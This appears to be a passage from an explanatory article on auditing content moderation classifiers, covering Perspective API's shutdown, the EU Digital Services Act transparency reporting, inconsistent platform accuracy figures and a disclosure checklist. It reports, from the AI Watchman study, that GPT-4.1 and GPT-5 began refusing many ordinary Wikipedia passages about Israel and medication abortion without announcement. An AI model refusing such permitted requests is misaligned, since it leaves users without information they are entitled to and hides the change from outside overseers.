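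The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance later put IndieLabel online and let users send reports to its public database of AI flaws, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit!* A more recent project, *MonitrLLM* (2026), lets communities collect their members' real conversations with chatbots, along with what each person wanted and whether the chatbot helped. It could reveal that a chatbot often blocks questions about a particular community. But it evaluates chatbots rather than the classifiers that moderate posts, so it isn't a direct replacement for IndieLabel.

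### Repeating an audit after Perspective closes

Perspective API stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026, so researchers who didn't already have access can't audit it before it closes at the end of the year. After that, nobody will be able to test it on new text.

Repeat audits were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a public set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The texts were the same, so a study comparing old scores with new ones could have reported a large fall in toxicity that never happened.

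Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but they can't test how Perspective would score later slang or new sentences that differ only in the identity group they mention. For privacy and copyright reasons, the archive holds identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers may be unable to recover deleted posts.

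Regular tests can detect changes in systems that are still running. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, which tests several systems biweekly with the same 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. It sends the passages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint for classification and prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change.

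Both changes coincided with political disputes, but Dai and colleagues treat this only as something to investigate further. The changes were in the chatbots' refusals rather than the endpoint's verdicts, but anyone who can query a classifier could monitor it in the same way. Most flags on Wikipedia's neutral prose are easy to recognise as mistakes, but testing a classifier on that prose can't show how it handles dialect, jokes or reclaimed slurs. A monitor for social media would need to include those too.

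### What the EU requires platforms to publish

Besides the reasons owed to each affected user, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give outsiders information about automated moderation:

- Article 15: publish indicators of how accurate automated moderation is and how often it errs.
- Article 24: send each statement of reasons to a public Transparency Database without undue delay.
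- Article 40: give vetted researchers access to data from the largest services.
- Article 42: break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, if the platform has at least 45 million users in the EU.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, former Canva data scientist Max Davy argues that most of the required figures are the wrong ones and traces them to a 2020 questionnaire that listed what companies already published. The figures are mainly counts, which can't show whether decisions were right. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more permitted posts, but it doesn't give an error rate, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal.

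The rules have since improved. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) announced common templates from July 2025, in which platforms are asked to report precision and recall as well as accuracy. Platforms published the first reports in February 2026 and the second in August, according to the moderation company Checkstep.

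### Problems in the reported accuracy figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight platforms. The table gives the overall figures the platforms reported. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
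|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

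The calculation works because accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together determine the share $p$ of tested items that broke the rules, if all three come from the same test:

$$p = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that the classifier got wrong. The denominator is the number of violations it missed plus the number of permitted items it wrongly flagged, divided by the number of rule-breaking items.

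YouTube's figures for users' content imply that its systems missed 99.85% of violations, a recall of 0.15%. Accuracy was still 98.9%, because about 99% of the items were permitted. YouTube may have defined recall unusually, but the figures don't show how.

X's figures imply that three-quarters of its test items broke the rules, far more than in ordinary traffic. If only 1% of posts broke the rules and X's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 99.8% to about 63%. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one test, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%. Some platforms may have averaged separate results or used a different sample for each measure, in which case the last column doesn't show the true share of their test items that broke the rules. Either way, readers can't rank the platforms from these reports.

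The breakdown by language is incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, X covered seven and LinkedIn 22, although Trujillo and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Figures by country can hide poor performance in less common languages. If a classifier works well in German but badly in Turkish, Germany's average will mostly reflect the German posts.

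The EU's instructions, which Checkstep quotes, assign each item to the language of the part that broke the rules. A German video with hateful English subtitles counts as English. If the speech and subtitles break the rules equally, the video counts in both languages, and if only the images do, it counts in neither. This is a sensible way to find languages the system moderates poorly, but it doesn't separate dialects or groups of users.

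The DSA's language rule also leaves out languages such as Arabic that have no official status in the EU. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cite an internal Meta figure that a whistleblower leaked. Meta's software for finding terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. If that means 77% of deletions were wrong, precision was only 23%. A platform could comply with the rule without publishing such a figure for Arabic.

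### What the Transparency Database can show

The eight platforms sent 630 million statements to the database in the second half of 2025. The database contains no posts because it must exclude personal data, so a reader can't check whether a removal was right. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that platforms also don't have to state the language of the post. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the database's form against ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, and found that the form fully answered four. The form does identify the platform, the facts the platform relied on and whether the decision was automated.

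The European Commission says that people can now easily compare how much content different platforms moderate. Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms' own figures don't match those in the database. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database has only 170,000. Facebook's two totals were much closer, at 172 million and 184 million.

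The records of automation also conflict. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statement in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though it typically made them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right or why they differ. Until platforms explain the differences, the database is poor evidence of how often moderation is fully automated.

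Meta's voluntary reports also have gaps. Meta publishes precision only as a global average for each service. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but did not give their number, the dates or the languages. Meta also said it had started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If this AI shares blind spots with the AI that removes violations, both will miss the same posts and the reported rate will be too low.

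### The EFF's recommendations and the Oversight Board's inquiry

York and McSherry made eight recommendations in July 2026. Software should help human moderators, not replace them, and people should decide appeals promptly. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation, publish assessments of its effects on human rights, and audit their outside vendors. They should also audit their own systems for bias, especially bias affecting marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with little training data. Lawmakers should not require automated moderation or dictate technical choices that favour particular kinds of expression.

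These duties are reasonable, but the list leaves most of the checking to the companies. The EFF doesn't ask them to let outsiders query their classifiers, and it doesn't specify which error rates they should publish. A company could follow all of the EFF's advice to companies and still leave outsiders unable to repeat its audits.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has more access. On 1 October 2026 it opened an inquiry into LLM moderation with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which asked for public comments on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when to escalate cases, how to prevent bias and invented output, how well LLMs work in less-resourced languages, and how to test and audit them. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

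The Oversight Board will use early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system. This could let the Board examine faults that outsiders can't test for, but readers can't check its conclusions unless it publishes its test method and error rates. The Board itself has called for independent oversight and for enough data to assess how well the system performs.

### A disclosure checklist

A platform that wants outsiders to be able to check its classifier should publish or provide:

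1. The exact rule text given to the model, with the date of every change.
2. The version of each model and its threshold. When the platform replaces a model, it should keep the old version available for a time, or save its verdicts on a fixed public test set.
3. Who labelled the training and test data, what instructions they had, and how often they disagreed.
4. False-positive and false-negative rates for each language and each group at risk, with intervals, the number of posts tested and the share of them that broke the rules.
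5. The number of decisions made by matching software, by AI and by people, and the results and waiting times of appeals, all by language.
6. A way for approved outsiders to send test posts to the classifier without publishing them.
7. The findings of each audit and the changes made in response, with error rates before and after on the same test.

The requirements on versions, annotators and audit findings follow Hartmann and colleagues, who set out ten requirements for any successor to Perspective. They found no available classifier with both a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear description of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

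### Objections to full disclosure

Disclosure can help people evade the rules. A spammer with the model, the prompt and the threshold could privately test thousands of wordings until one passed. This risk is a good reason to keep some spam filters secret, but a weak reason to hide the rules on hate speech or the rate at which a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts. A high miss rate in one language is more sensitive because abusers could exploit it. A platform could give that figure to a regulator immediately and publish it after a fixed period.

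Privacy is a harder problem, because an auditor judging a removal may need the post, the conversation around it and the identity of the person it was about. An auditor tracing a bias may also need details about the annotators that could identify them. Vetted researchers could examine this material under the platform's control, as Article 40 might allow, and publish only totals. The public would then have to trust the researchers, which is still better than trusting only the company.

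Measuring errors in every language is also expensive. If hateful posts are as rare as Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, people would have to label about 34,000 random posts in each language to find 100 hateful ones, or some 830,000 posts across the EU's 24 languages. Weighted sampling of high-scoring posts, as in the minimal audit, would greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The largest platforms can afford this. A small forum can't, but it could rely on a published audit of an open model and publish its own prompt and threshold.

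Facebook raised another objection in 2019, when experts it had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures, although it already used such measures internally. Ambiguity does make a single error rate less meaningful, but a company can deal with that by also publishing how often its reviewers disagree.

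### Whether audits lead to corrections

The clearest evidence that outside audits lead to improvements comes from face recognition. The Gender Shades audits tested commercial systems on people with different skin tones. Dai and colleagues report that repeated audits helped companies reduce their error rates on darker skin but did not eliminate the problem. Repeated audits can also show that a correction has failed, as when successive investigations of housing advertisements on Facebook kept finding violations of anti-discrimination law.

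Users have also had some success. In 2020, Twitter users found that the site's image-cropping software tended to favour white faces and women, although Twitter's own tests had found no such bias. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that such audits have led large companies to change algorithms or stop using them. Withdrawing an algorithm ends its harm, but doesn't show that anyone can build a fairer one.

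There is weaker evidence that faults in moderation classifiers get corrected. The IndieLabel study produced reports of faults but did not test a repaired model. Jigsaw itself published an early finding that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. Later audits found that Perspective over-flagged LGBTQ+ content. Jigsaw may have reduced the problem in between, but outsiders can't measure how much any one repair helped because Perspective's versions aren't numbered.
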